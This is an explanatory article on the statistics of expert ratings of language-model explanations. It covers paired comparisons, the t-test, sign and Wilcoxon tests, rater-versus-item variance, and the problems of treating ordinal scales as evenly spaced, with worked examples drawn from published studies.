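# Expert ratings of explanations written by language models: paired comparisons, p-values and what they show about quality

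## How experts rate explanations and how two systems are compared

In expert rating, people who know a field read a passage and score it on a short scale, most often from 1 to 5. Researchers use this method to judge explanations written by language models, which are computer programs that learn to generate text by training on a very large body of writing. An explanation here is text that gives reasons for an answer or a prediction, such as why a scan suggests pneumonia or why a guideline recommends surgery over radiotherapy. Most published ratings come from medicine, but the method works the same way in any field with specialists.

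Automatic scores are cheaper than human ratings. Many of them count the words and word pairs that a text shares with a reference version, so they can miss differences in meaning that a human reader sees at once. *How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the reference sentence "The boy walked his dog yesterday". A version in which the boy walked his pet and a version in which he ate his dog get the same result on one widely used score.

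These studies usually compare two systems, a baseline that

produces explanations in the existing way and a treatment that produces them in a new way. The treatment may be a newer model, the same model with a different instruction, or the same model with access to documents. Both systems explain the same set of items, where an item is one case, question or report. Experts score the explanations, and the researchers report each system's average score, often with a p-value.

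Researchers have not always described these steps. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences on language technology. Those with expert judges used between one and four. Only 12.5% of the papers gave design details such as the order of the items or how the researchers randomised it, and 33% reported any statistical analysis of the human scores.

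### One study from start to finish

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, August 2026) illustrates the whole procedure. The study tested whether language models answer questions about mouth cancer better when they can draw on the German clinical guideline. The experts rated answers rather than explanations in the strict sense, but the design is the same.

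Two oral surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician first wrote 50 questions on 17 topics, from risk factors to rehabilitation, and two reviewers took a reference answer to each question from the guideline. The choice of items limits what the scores can measure. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used 30 posts drawn at random from an online forum where members of the public ask doctors questions. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* sampled questions that the models had answered incorrectly, so the experts rated explanations of incorrect answers, and their ratings may not apply to explanations of correct ones.

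Five models then answered every question in two conditions. In the baseline condition, each model received only the question and a standard instruction. In the treatment condition, it also received the five most relevant passages of the guideline, which a search program had found. The model, instruction and settings stayed the same because if the treatment had also used a different model, nobody could tell whether the passages or the model had made the difference.

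The researchers then blinded the experts to which system wrote each answer, so that their expectations about a system would not affect the scores. Even with the labels removed, citations could reveal the system, because a model with access to the guideline tends to cite it. In an earlier round, a system with guideline access had cited sources in 89.3% of its answers, compared with 6.0% to 25.3% for models without it. Vollmer and colleagues therefore used a program to delete such citations from every answer, shuffled the answers and gave them to the experts again.

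Vollmer and colleagues also checked whether the blinding had worked, which few studies do. They asked the experts to guess, for each answer, whether the model had used the guideline. Of 1,498 guesses, 98.5% were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers attributed this to leftover surface cues and, more tentatively, to the answers written with the guideline being better grounded and more complete. Because the experts could usually tell which answers used the guideline, their scores could reflect their opinion of guideline access in general, and the researchers did not base causal claims on them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. A reviewer compared feedback on student work from an AI system and a teacher without being told the source, and correctly identified all five AI texts and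 four of the teacher's five. Describing raters as "blinded" in a methods section means that the researchers removed the labels, but the raters may still have recognized the source.

Experts cannot judge some criteria blind. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared two explanations of a model's prediction about a patient. They first judged the medical reasoning and practical value of each without knowing which method had produced it. To judge faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reports what determined the model's output, they had to see the analysis each explanation was based on. The researchers locked the first two sets of scores before revealing the analyses in a separate window.

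The order in which raters see explanations can also affect their ratings. A rater who has just read an excellent explanation may mark the next one down, and a rater who has read thirty may be tired. Schuff and colleagues call the first problem a carry-over effect and recommend random order as one remedy. If the treatment always came second, its average rating would include any effect of that position. In *Explainable Innovation Engine* (2026), which tested a system for generating research ideas, experts saw two anonymous answers per question in random order. Labels can matter too. *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* randomly reassigned the names "Model A" and "Model B" for every item, so a rater who had come to like A had no reason to favour A on the next question.

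The experts work from a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what the scores mean. In the mouth cancer study, three surgeons rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity, and separately marked whether it contained invented content. Beforehand, they scored ten pilot answers together and discussed their disagreements. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians used five other criteria, including potential harm and whether the answer conveyed the right degree of urgency. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* and found that five-point scales were the most common. Such scales are ordinal, which means that their categories have an order but the step from 2 to 3 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

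Researchers often process these scores before running the statistical test. *Explainable Innovation Engine* combined four criteria into one score, weighting correctness at 0.35, usefulness at 0.30, novelty at 0.20, and explainability and consistency at 0.15. A one-point gain in correctness therefore counted more than twice as much as a one-point gain in explainability and consistency. The paper capped off-topic answers at 2.0, however well they read, and then averaged the five experts' scores for each question. Different weights could have produced a different winner.

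### Why the scores come in pairs

Questions differ in difficulty. Almost any system will score well on a question with a one-line answer in the guideline, and all of them may score poorly on a question about a rare complication. In the first round of the mouth cancer study, which compared six systems, differences between questions accounted for 70.9% of the variance in the accuracy scores. All other sources of variation, including differences in which questions each system answered well, accounted for the remaining 29%.

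Pairing takes this variation out. For each item, the researcher subtracts the baseline's rating from the treatment's:

$$D_i = T_i - B_i$$

Anything that raises or lowers both ratings by the same amount cancels out of $D_i$, including the difficulty of the item and, if the same person rated both texts, the rater's strictness. A strict expert who gives 2 and 3 and a generous one who gives 4 and 5 both contribute a difference of +1. Pairing can therefore greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If two systems' scores on the same questions correlate at 0.71, as the variance share in the mouth cancer study would imply, 50 questions answered by both systems estimate the average difference about as precisely as giving each system its own set of 170 questions.

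Pairing does not remove a preference that applies to only one of the two texts. An expert who recognises the treatment and gives it an extra half point each time will raise their average difference by half a point. Pairing scores from different occasions doesn't help either. Vollmer and colleagues had one system rated in both of their rounds, and its average accuracy rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between rounds. That shift is larger than the 0.61 effect of guideline access in the experts' ratings, so the researchers compared scores only within a round.

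The alternative to a paired comparison is to show each rater only one of the two versions. This prevents a rater's view of one version from affecting their rating of the other, but it needs more raters and requires unpaired tests. When only a handful of specialists are available, nearly all researchers use paired comparisons.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, errors and interval

Suppose the differences average 0.4 points in the treatment's favour. The researchers rated only some of the possible cases, and a different selection would have given a different average. Statistical tests account for this uncertainty.

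A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two systems do equally well across the population of items from which the sample was drawn. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A two-sided p-value counts extreme results in both directions. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because its calculation assumes that hypothesis.

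One of two possible errors is a false positive, or Type I error, in which the researcher rejects a true null hypothesis and reports a difference where there is none. With a threshold of 0.05 and a sound test, this happens in about 5% of comparisons with no real difference. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of comparisons. *Explainable Innovation Engine* makes 24. If the systems had been equal in all of them, and the comparisons independent, that chance would have been about 71%. The paper uses a standard correction, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on.

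A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a real difference, and small samples make it likely. The pharmacology comparison used only five pairs of feedback texts. The researchers found no significant difference on any criterion, with every p above 0.23, and rightly advised caution. Urbano (2026) simulated samples of five pairs in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, a paper on evaluating search engines, and found that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test practically never rejects the null hypothesis at that size. Five differences can have 32 patterns of plus and minus signs, and even when all five point the same way, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold. Researchers should work out power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, before collecting any scores; Schuff and colleagues cite 80% as the usual minimum.

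A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value because it is in points on the rating scale. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated this way would contain the true average difference. In the mouth cancer study, the average difference in the experts' ratings was 0.61 points, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.74. The researchers also had a language model score the answers. In those scores, the gain was 0.94 points for the model Mistral, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.30, and 0.36 points for DeepSeek, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.72. The DeepSeek result is not significant because its interval includes zero, but the interval also includes gains of up to 0.72 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that guideline access made no difference to DeepSeek.

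### The paired t-test, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Each of these tests works on the paired differences alone. They vary in how much of each difference they use.

The paired t-test uses the full numerical value. The researcher computes the mean of the differences, $\bar{D}$, and their standard deviation, $s_D$, which measures how widely they scatter. With $n$ pairs, the test statistic is

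$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how much the mean would vary from sample to sample. The researcher obtains p by comparing $t$ with the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Zeros and ties need no special treatment. A pair with equal ratings enters as a difference of 0 and pulls the mean towards zero. However, the calculation treats every one-point step on the scale as equally large.

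The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, so a three-point win counts the same as a one-point win. The researcher discards the zeros and counts how many of the remaining differences are positive. If the systems were equally good, each of these differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

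The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falls between them, because it uses the direction of each difference and how its size ranks among the others. van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test*, illustrate it with three students whose exam scores change by +1, −1 and +3 after tutoring.

1. Ignore the signs and rank the differences by size. The two 1s tie for ranks 1 and 2, so each gets the average, 1.5. The 3 gets rank 3.
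2. Put the signs back: +1.5, −1.5, +3.
3. Add the positive ranks and the negative ranks separately. This gives $W^+ = 4.5$ and $W^- = 1.5$.

Some authors report $W^+$, some the smaller of the two sums, and some, like van Doorn and colleagues, the difference between them, here 3. The p-value is the same in each case. If the null hypothesis holds and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The exact test therefore calculates the p-value as the share of all $2^n$ sign patterns whose rank sums are at least as uneven as the observed ones. For larger samples, software usually uses a normal approximation instead. It divides the distance between $W^+$ and its expected value by the standard deviation, then uses the normal distribution to find the p-value. A continuity correction first reduces that distance by 0.5, because a smooth curve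 is being used to approximate rank sums, which change in steps.

The approximation is very close when measurements are finely graded. The documentation for SciPy, a scientific software library for the programming language Python, illustrates the test with the heights of 15 pairs of corn plants, data that Frank Wilcoxon used in 1945. No two differences are equal in size and none is zero. The exact p is 0.0413 and the approximate p is 0.0409. Thirteen of the 15 differences are positive, so a sign test, which ignores their size, gives p = 0.007. The Wilcoxon test gives a higher p because it ranks the differences by size, and the two negative ones are among the largest.

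When explanations are rated on a five-point scale, most differences between paired ratings are −1, 0 or +1, so ties and zeros are common. Methods differ in how they handle the zeros. Wilcoxon's original signed-rank test drops them. In 1959 John Pratt proposed ranking them with the other differences but leaving them out of the rank sums, which gives the nonzero differences higher ranks. Another method divides the zeros' ranks equally between the two sums. SciPy drops zeros by default. R has moved to Pratt's method, for exact p-values from version 4.6.0 and for approximate ones from 4.7.0, according to R Core Team's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*.

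Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so when ratings are averaged, two differences that should both equal 0.05 can come out slightly unequal, and the program then ranks one as larger. In a four-pair example in SciPy's documentation, this error alone changes p from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences before ranking them prevents it. R uses the same command for the paired and unpaired tests, and it runs the unpaired test unless the user asks for the paired one.

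### Ten differences, several p-values

An invented example shows how far the tests can diverge. One expert scores a baseline and a treatment explanation for each of ten cases, and the paired differences are

+1, +1, 0, 0, +1, +1, 0, +1, −1, 0.

The treatment did better on five cases and worse on one, and four were level. The mean difference is 0.4.

For the t-test, the standard deviation is 0.70 and the standard error is 0.70/√10 = 0.221. So t = 0.4/0.221 = 1.81, and with nine degrees of freedom p is about 0.10. The 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about −0.10 to 0.90.

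The sign test leaves out the four zeros, so six differences remain, five of them positive. If neither system tends to score higher, each sign is like a fair coin toss, and six tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes. Seven of those have five or more heads and seven have five or more tails, so p = 14/64, or 0.22.

The six nonzero differences all have the same size, so in the Wilcoxon test they share ranks 1 to 6 and each gets the average, 3.5. This gives $W^+ = 17.5$ and $W^- = 3.5$. Because the ranks are equal, $W^+$ is 3.5 times the number of positive differences. The test therefore uses only the signs of the differences, and the exact p is again 14/64. Pratt's method changes each rank from 3.5 to 7.5 but doesn't change the exact p.

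The normal approximation gives a p-value well below 0.22. $W^+$ has an expected value of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 4.29, so the observed 17.5 is 1.63 standard deviations above the expected value and p is about 0.10. The usual continuity correction of 0.5 raises p only to 0.13. It is too small here because it suits rank sums that move in steps of 1, and the ties make these move in steps of 3.5. A correction of half that step, 1.75, would bring the approximation to 0.22.

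| Test on the same ten differences | Statistic | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | t = 1.81 | 0.10 |
| Sign test, exact | 5 of 6 positive | 0.22 |
| Wilcoxon, exact | W⁺ = 17.5 | 0.22 |
| Wilcoxon, normal approximation, no correction | z = 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Wilcoxon, normal approximation, correction of 0.5 | z = 1.52 | 0.13 |

Which of these p-values a paper reports may depend on the software. SciPy now enumerates all sign patterns when there are ties or zeros and at most 13 pairs, so its default result here is 0.22. With 14 pairs, it would use the normal approximation without a continuity correction. R now also computes an exact p-value by default for fewer than 50 values, even with ties. In 2021, any tie made R use the normal approximation, according to the documentation quoted in Wolfgang (2021), *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*, a message to the R mailing list. With R's default continuity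 correction, the ten ratings would have produced 0.13 at that time. If a methods section says only "Wilcoxon signed-rank test", readers can't tell which calculation was used.

None of the p-values in the table is below 0.05, but a one-point change in one rating would bring one of them below it. If the expert had rated the two explanations equal in the ninth case instead of preferring the baseline by a point, the t-test would give p = 0.015, while the sign test and the exact Wilcoxon test would give 0.06. Statisticians disagree about which test suits ordinal ratings, so a researcher could defend calling the result either significant or not significant.

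The tests use only the differences between paired scores, so none of these numbers measures the quality of the explanations. The p-values in the table would be the same whether the treatment raised five explanations from 1 (useless) to 2 (poor) or from 4 to 5.

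## Three specialists and ten patient cases: whose opinions the average represents

The invented example had one expert, but published studies usually have several and report an average over experts and cases. That average represents the opinions of the experts who gave the scores. Researchers often want to draw conclusions about specialists in general, but that takes much more evidence.

In *TT-XAI*, presented at a machine-learning workshop, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tried to explain predictions that a patient would have a long hospital stay. They took the discharge notes for 467 kidney-stone admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records, and counted a stay as long if it exceeded the median. The notes are long and repetitive, so the researchers used a program to extract keywords from each one. In the baseline, a language model received the full note and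 gave one to three reasoning steps. In the treatment, it received the keywords followed by the same note.

For the expert ratings, the researchers picked ten patients at random and took one pair of explanations for each. Three medical specialists rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity and clinical usefulness, without knowing which method had produced which text.

The specialists rated summaries of the explanations, which another language model had condensed to at most three bullet points each to make them quicker to read. The researchers gave that model the extracted keywords along with each explanation. If they did this for both methods, as the description suggests, the keywords also influenced the baseline texts, which may have narrowed the gap between the methods. The condensing model may also have removed faults or introduced new ones, so the full explanations might have scored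 differently.

| | Full note only | Keywords and full note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 | +0.38 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 | +1.45 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.15 | +0.57 |

Miok and colleagues describe the result as "a moderate but consistent improvement" and report no significance test for it. "Consistent" is a poor description, because the gain depends heavily on one person. The three specialists' differences add up to 1.71 points, and Specialist 2 accounts for 1.45 of them, or about 85%. Specialist 3 slightly preferred the baseline. The average gain would be 0.13 without Specialist 2 and 0.92 without Specialist 3.

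The averages also don't fit ten scores per specialist and method. The average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, so it can be 2.7 but not 2.73. The published averages would need at least 11 scores for the baseline and 9 for the treatment. These add up to 20, the number of texts in ten pairs, so someone may have filed one text under the wrong method. The calculations below use the published averages unchanged.

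### Testing three differences

To test whether other specialists would also prefer the keyword version, the simplest method is to treat each specialist's difference as one observation. The three differences have a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so the standard error is 0.80/√3 = 0.46. This gives t = 1.23 with two degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.34. With so few degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about −1.4 to 2.6. The largest possible difference is 4 points, so this interval excludes very little. Specialists in general might prefer the baseline by more than a point or the keyword version by two and a half.

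The t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with three values. A sign-flip test doesn't need this assumption. Like the exact Wilcoxon test, it counts sign patterns, but it adds up the differences themselves instead of their ranks. Three differences have eight possible sign patterns. The observed pattern gives a total of 1.71, and only the pattern with three plus signs gives a larger one, 1.95. Reversing all the signs in these two patterns gives two more with equally large negative totals. Four of the eight patterns are therefore at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.50.

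If all three specialists had preferred the treatment, p would still have been 2/8, or 0.25. With $R$ raters the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^R} = 2^{1-R}$$

*Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves the same lower limit on the p-value for sign-flip tests in regressions, where the exponent depends on the number of independent signs. A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least six raters, all leaning the same way. Five are too few, just as five pairs of texts were too few in the pharmacology study.

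A high p-value from three observations is therefore weak evidence that there is no difference. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) shows this limit in tests of small improvements to image and text classifiers. Du trained each old and new version three times in matched pairs. On one text task the new version gained 1.03 percentage points on average, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. The exact value is 0.25, and the gap comes from sampling the sign patterns at random. An unpaired t-test on the same data gave 0.003. Du regards the more conservative sign-flip test as a useful safeguard with so few runs and expects it to detect moderate gains with five or more. With exactly five, however, the result would not be significant even if the new version did better in every pair.

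A t-test can produce a small p-value from three raters if they nearly agree. Differences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would give p = 0.009. That result would depend heavily on the assumption of normality, because three numbers give only a very rough estimate of the spread among specialists in general.

### New specialists, new patients or both

The calculation with three specialists treats them as a sample from a larger group but takes the ten patients as given, so it tests whether other specialists would prefer the keyword versions for these same patients. A researcher could instead average the three specialists' scores for each patient and use the ten resulting differences to test whether these same specialists would prefer the keyword versions for other patients. Most readers of a paper want to know about other specialists and other patients at once, which neither calculation tests.

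Statisticians call a factor random if they treat its members as a sample, and fixed if they want conclusions about those members only. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a statistics tutorial, warns that averaging over the raters and testing only across items can produce conclusions that hold only for those raters. Mixed models can treat raters and items as random in one analysis.

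To see how much each sample contributes to the uncertainty, write the difference that rater $r$ gives for item $i$ as

$$D_{ri} = \delta + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true average difference across all raters and items. The term $a_r$ is how much more than average this rater favours the treatment, and $b_i$ is how much better than average the treatment does on this item. Everything else goes into $e_{ri}$. The rater's strictness has already cancelled out. If $R$ raters all score the same $I$ items, the variance of the mean difference is

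$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{RI}$$

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for psychology experiments in which every participant responds to every picture or word under both conditions.

Adding patient cases shrinks the second and third terms towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the number of cases. A thousand more cases would give a very precise measurement of how much these three specialists like the keyword versions, but no information about what other specialists prefer.

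We can't estimate all three variances for the kidney-stone study from its published averages. The variance among the specialists' differences, 0.64, combines the rater variance with a tenth of the residual variance. Suppose, for illustration, that the rater variance is 0.5, the item variance 0.3 and the residual variance 1.0. The combined figure would then be 0.6.

| Raters | Cases | Paired ratings | Part due to raters | Part due to cases | Residual part | Standard error |
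|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.167 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.167 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.22 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings by adding cases would reduce the standard error from 0.48 to 0.42, while collecting them by adding raters would more than halve it. But with only ten cases, no number of raters can remove the variance of 0.030 that comes from the choice of cases.

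Radiologists have planned studies around this problem for years. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of scan. They calculate how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy. For the conclusion to apply to other radiologists and other patients, a study with five radiologists would need 213 patients, and one with eight would need 134. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

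Psychologists tend to have the opposite problem. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or objects for them to judge. They show that if one sample stays small, enlarging the other raises statistical power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, give an extreme example from their own data. Eight language models summarised the emotion of sentences in emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated the results from 1 to 5. Each speaker rated all eight models on 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Although these were not expert ratings of explanations, the study used the same design and had far more items than most expert studies can include.

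Their analysis divides the models' mean square (11.85), which measures how far the models' averages differ, by the residual mean square (0.64), which measures chance variation. This gives F = 18.6 and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, but it treats the three raters as fixed. To draw conclusions about other Bangla speakers, the researchers divide instead by the mean square for disagreement among raters about which models are better (20.25), which gives F = 0.59 and p = 0.76. The raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed on average. Nineteen of the 28 differences between models were significant in paired tests across sentences, but none were significant in tests across raters.

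Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and one model ranged from first place to last depending on who was left out. This was partly because the raters had different tastes. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, and another gave no more for longer answers. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because the mean square for models is smaller than the mean square for disagreement. The usual estimate of the true variance between models is therefore zero, and no panel can reliably rank equally good systems. As the researchers acknowledge, all these estimates come from only three raters, so they are rough.

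### Why thirty ratings are fewer than thirty observations

A single t-test on all thirty paired ratings from three specialists and ten patients treats the ratings as independent. With the illustrative variances above, a single paired rating has a total variance of 1.8, so the standard error would be √(1.8/30) = 0.245, about half the 0.48 in the table. A gain of 0.57 would then give t = 2.33 and p of about 0.03, compared with p = 0.34 when each specialist counts as one observation.

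The thirty ratings are not independent because each specialist's preferences affect all ten of their ratings. If Specialist 2 dislikes the style of the baseline texts, the baseline's score drops for patient after patient, and the t-test would count each drop as new evidence that specialists in general dislike that style. Ratings for the same patient are also related, since informative keywords for a patient can improve the treatment's score from all three specialists.

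Each rater's scores form a group, and ignoring variation in an effect between groups can produce many false positives. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports simulations of grouped data in which the true average effect was zero but the effect varied between groups. Tests that ignored this variation gave false positives in about 20% to 50% of cases, and even a small amount of variation could bring the rate to about 20%.

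Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with real ratings. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between two models, one of which they deliberately made worse. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. When they kept the same raters across conversations, it was 0.045. Both are below 0.05, but ignoring who gave the ratings made the evidence look considerably stronger than it was.

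Readers can rarely correct for this. Pandita and colleagues note that datasets typically have three to five ratings per item and often don't record which rater gave which score. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reviews studies in which radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. The review warns that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because none of the studies had published results by radiologist and scan.

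Running a model repeatedly on the same case creates the same problem. In a separate part of the kidney-stone study, Miok and colleagues generated five explanations per prompt for each of 20 patients, or a hundred per prompt. The average score was 3.86 for the full note alone and 4.01 with keywords. Language models choose their words partly at random, and reruns help average out that variation, but they add no patients. If the differences from reruns of one patient correlate at 0.5, the hundred differences carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. A test that treated all hundred as independent would then find a significant difference about 26% of the time when there was none. The gap here would not be significant even if the scores were two independent sets of a hundred, since the published standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.5 would give a t of only 0.68.

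It is also unclear who gave these scores. The methods section names LLaMA 3 70B, a language model from Meta, but the text and table in the results section name experts. The heading above that table refers to evaluation with language models, so the model is the likelier source. If so, the 3.86 and 4.01 come from a single rater that is not a medical specialist, and they can't be added to the evidence from the three specialists.

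### When a fixed panel is enough

A study may not need to represent all specialists. If three urologists run the only clinic that will use a system, their opinions are the ones that matter, and only the cases are a sample. It is then correct to treat the raters as fixed, and the smaller standard error is legitimate. Hillis and Schartz recommend this analysis as a first step in establishing a result whenever a study has fewer than four readers. In their example with five radiologists, it reduces the number of patients needed from 213 to 126. They also ask researchers to state which population their conclusions apply to, which many papers do not do.

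*Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* shows how to handle the choice openly. Four experienced chest radiologists and one trainee rated the quality of scans. The researchers treated them as a fixed panel because there were only five, but also repeated the analysis treating them as a random sample. In the repeated analysis, the confidence intervals were wider, and for full-dose scans, one new method's advantage over the older one on two of the quality questions was no longer significant. Reporting both analyses lets readers see which results depend on these five people.

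For the kidney-stone study, a fixed-panel test would average the three specialists' differences for each patient and compare the ten averages with zero. If no ratings were missing, a mean gain of 0.57 would be significant in a paired t-test if the ten averages had a standard deviation below about 0.80. Readers cannot check this because the paper does not give scores by patient. A significant result would support the claim that this panel, on average, prefers the condensed keyword versions for patients like these, but not that every member does. The clinic would still want to know that Specialist 3 saw no benefit.

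Miok and colleagues make the broader claim that keyword-guided prompts produce explanations that are easier to interpret and act on. They also acknowledge that the human evaluation was limited and call for more raters. If specialists in general differ as much as these three did, and the true gain is 0.57, a study would need about 18 specialists rating the same ten cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain.

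## Choosing a test for ordinal ratings: two papers of 2026

The calculations for the kidney-stone study averaged and subtracted ratings as if every step on the scale were equally large, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee. Researchers who worry about this often switch to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many textbooks recommend for ordinal data. Two papers from 2026 advise against it, one because the test subtracts ratings and the other because it assumes the differences are symmetrically distributed. They disagree about whether a t-test is any better.

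### The subtraction inside the Wilcoxon test

In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out that the signed-rank test subtracts the ratings and then ranks the differences. This requires deciding whether a gain from 4 to 5 is larger or smaller than a drop from 3 to 1. Subtraction makes the drop larger because it counts every step as one unit, but the order of the categories alone doesn't establish that.

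An invented example shows how much can depend on this. An expert rates explanations of eight cases. The treatment raises the rating from 4 to 5 in six cases and lowers it from 3 to 1 in the other two. Now suppose the researcher codes the top category as 9 instead of 5. The order of the categories and the expert's opinions stay the same.

| Test on the same eight cases | p with top category coded 5 | p with top category coded 9 |
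|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Wilcoxon, exact | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Sign test, exact | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With the usual coding, the two drops are the largest differences and get the highest ranks. With the new coding, the six gains become differences of 5 and outrank the drops. The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so it gives the same result with both codings.

Some statisticians had noticed this before. Urbano, who wrote the other 2026 paper, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks, and one argues that researchers can rank differences only if the steps between the original scores are equal. Most of the books that base the choice of test on the type of data still recommend the signed-rank test for ordinal scores.

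Syiem and Velloso searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers, for papers mentioning questionnaires or Likert scales, a common name for rating scales of this kind. They sampled 100 of the 558 papers at random and kept 94. Of the 527 tests they counted on ordinal data, 319 assumed equal steps between ratings. Of these, 165 were t-tests, analyses of variance and similar methods. The other 154 were non-parametric, meaning they don't assume a particular distribution such as the normal, and 61 of those were Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Being non-parametric doesn't make a test suitable for ordinal data, though a researcher can easily assume it does.

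Some papers also combined tests with inconsistent assumptions. A common first step was the Friedman test, which compares several systems using only how each participant's scores rank them. The most frequent follow-up was the signed-rank test, which relies on the assumption that the Friedman test avoids. With only two systems, the Friedman test amounts to a sign test.

### When an average can mislead

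The psychologist S. S. Stevens raised the general objection in 1946. He argued that researchers should use only statistics whose results stay the same under every coding that preserves the information in the data. For ordinal data that means every coding that keeps the order, and averages fail this requirement. If one system's explanations score 3, 3, 3 and 3 and another's score 2, 2, 2 and 5, the first system has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.75. If researchers code the top category as 9 instead of 5, the second system has the higher average, 3.75 compared with 3.

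Changing the numeric codes for ordinal answers can change significance as easily as the ranking. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, compares the life satisfaction of two pet owners and two people without pets. With the four answers coded 1 to 4, an unpaired t-test gives p = 0.106. With the codes 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, it gives p below 0.001. A test based on the ranks of the answers gives p = 0.33 with both sets of codes.

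Real scales can have very uneven steps, even though nobody would choose codes like 1000 and 1002. Sönning (2025), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, combined three studies in which people placed English adverbs on a scale from 0 to 10. "Slightly" averaged 2.4, "somewhat" 3.5 and "very much" 8.7. On a scale with those labels, the step from "somewhat" to "very much" would be almost five times the step from "slightly" to "somewhat". In the example above, coding the top category as 9 makes the last step five times as large as the others. A medical rubric with other labels may have more even steps, but readers can't tell that from the numbers printed beside the labels.

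Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that even if the steps are equal, making experts round their judgements to whole numbers can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose experts judge quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and always round up. System A produces explanations worth 1.9 and 3.9, which get ratings of 2 and 4. System B produces explanations worth 2.1 and 3.1, which get 3 and 4. A is better on average, at 2.9 compared with 2.6, but B has the higher average rating, at 3.5 compared with 3. Such a reversal requires a true difference of less than one point, which is common when a new system is only a small improvement. They therefore prefer continuous scales. They also note that of 38 papers on generated text in the review by Amidei and colleagues, 31 treated such ratings as evenly spaced and only one justified doing so.

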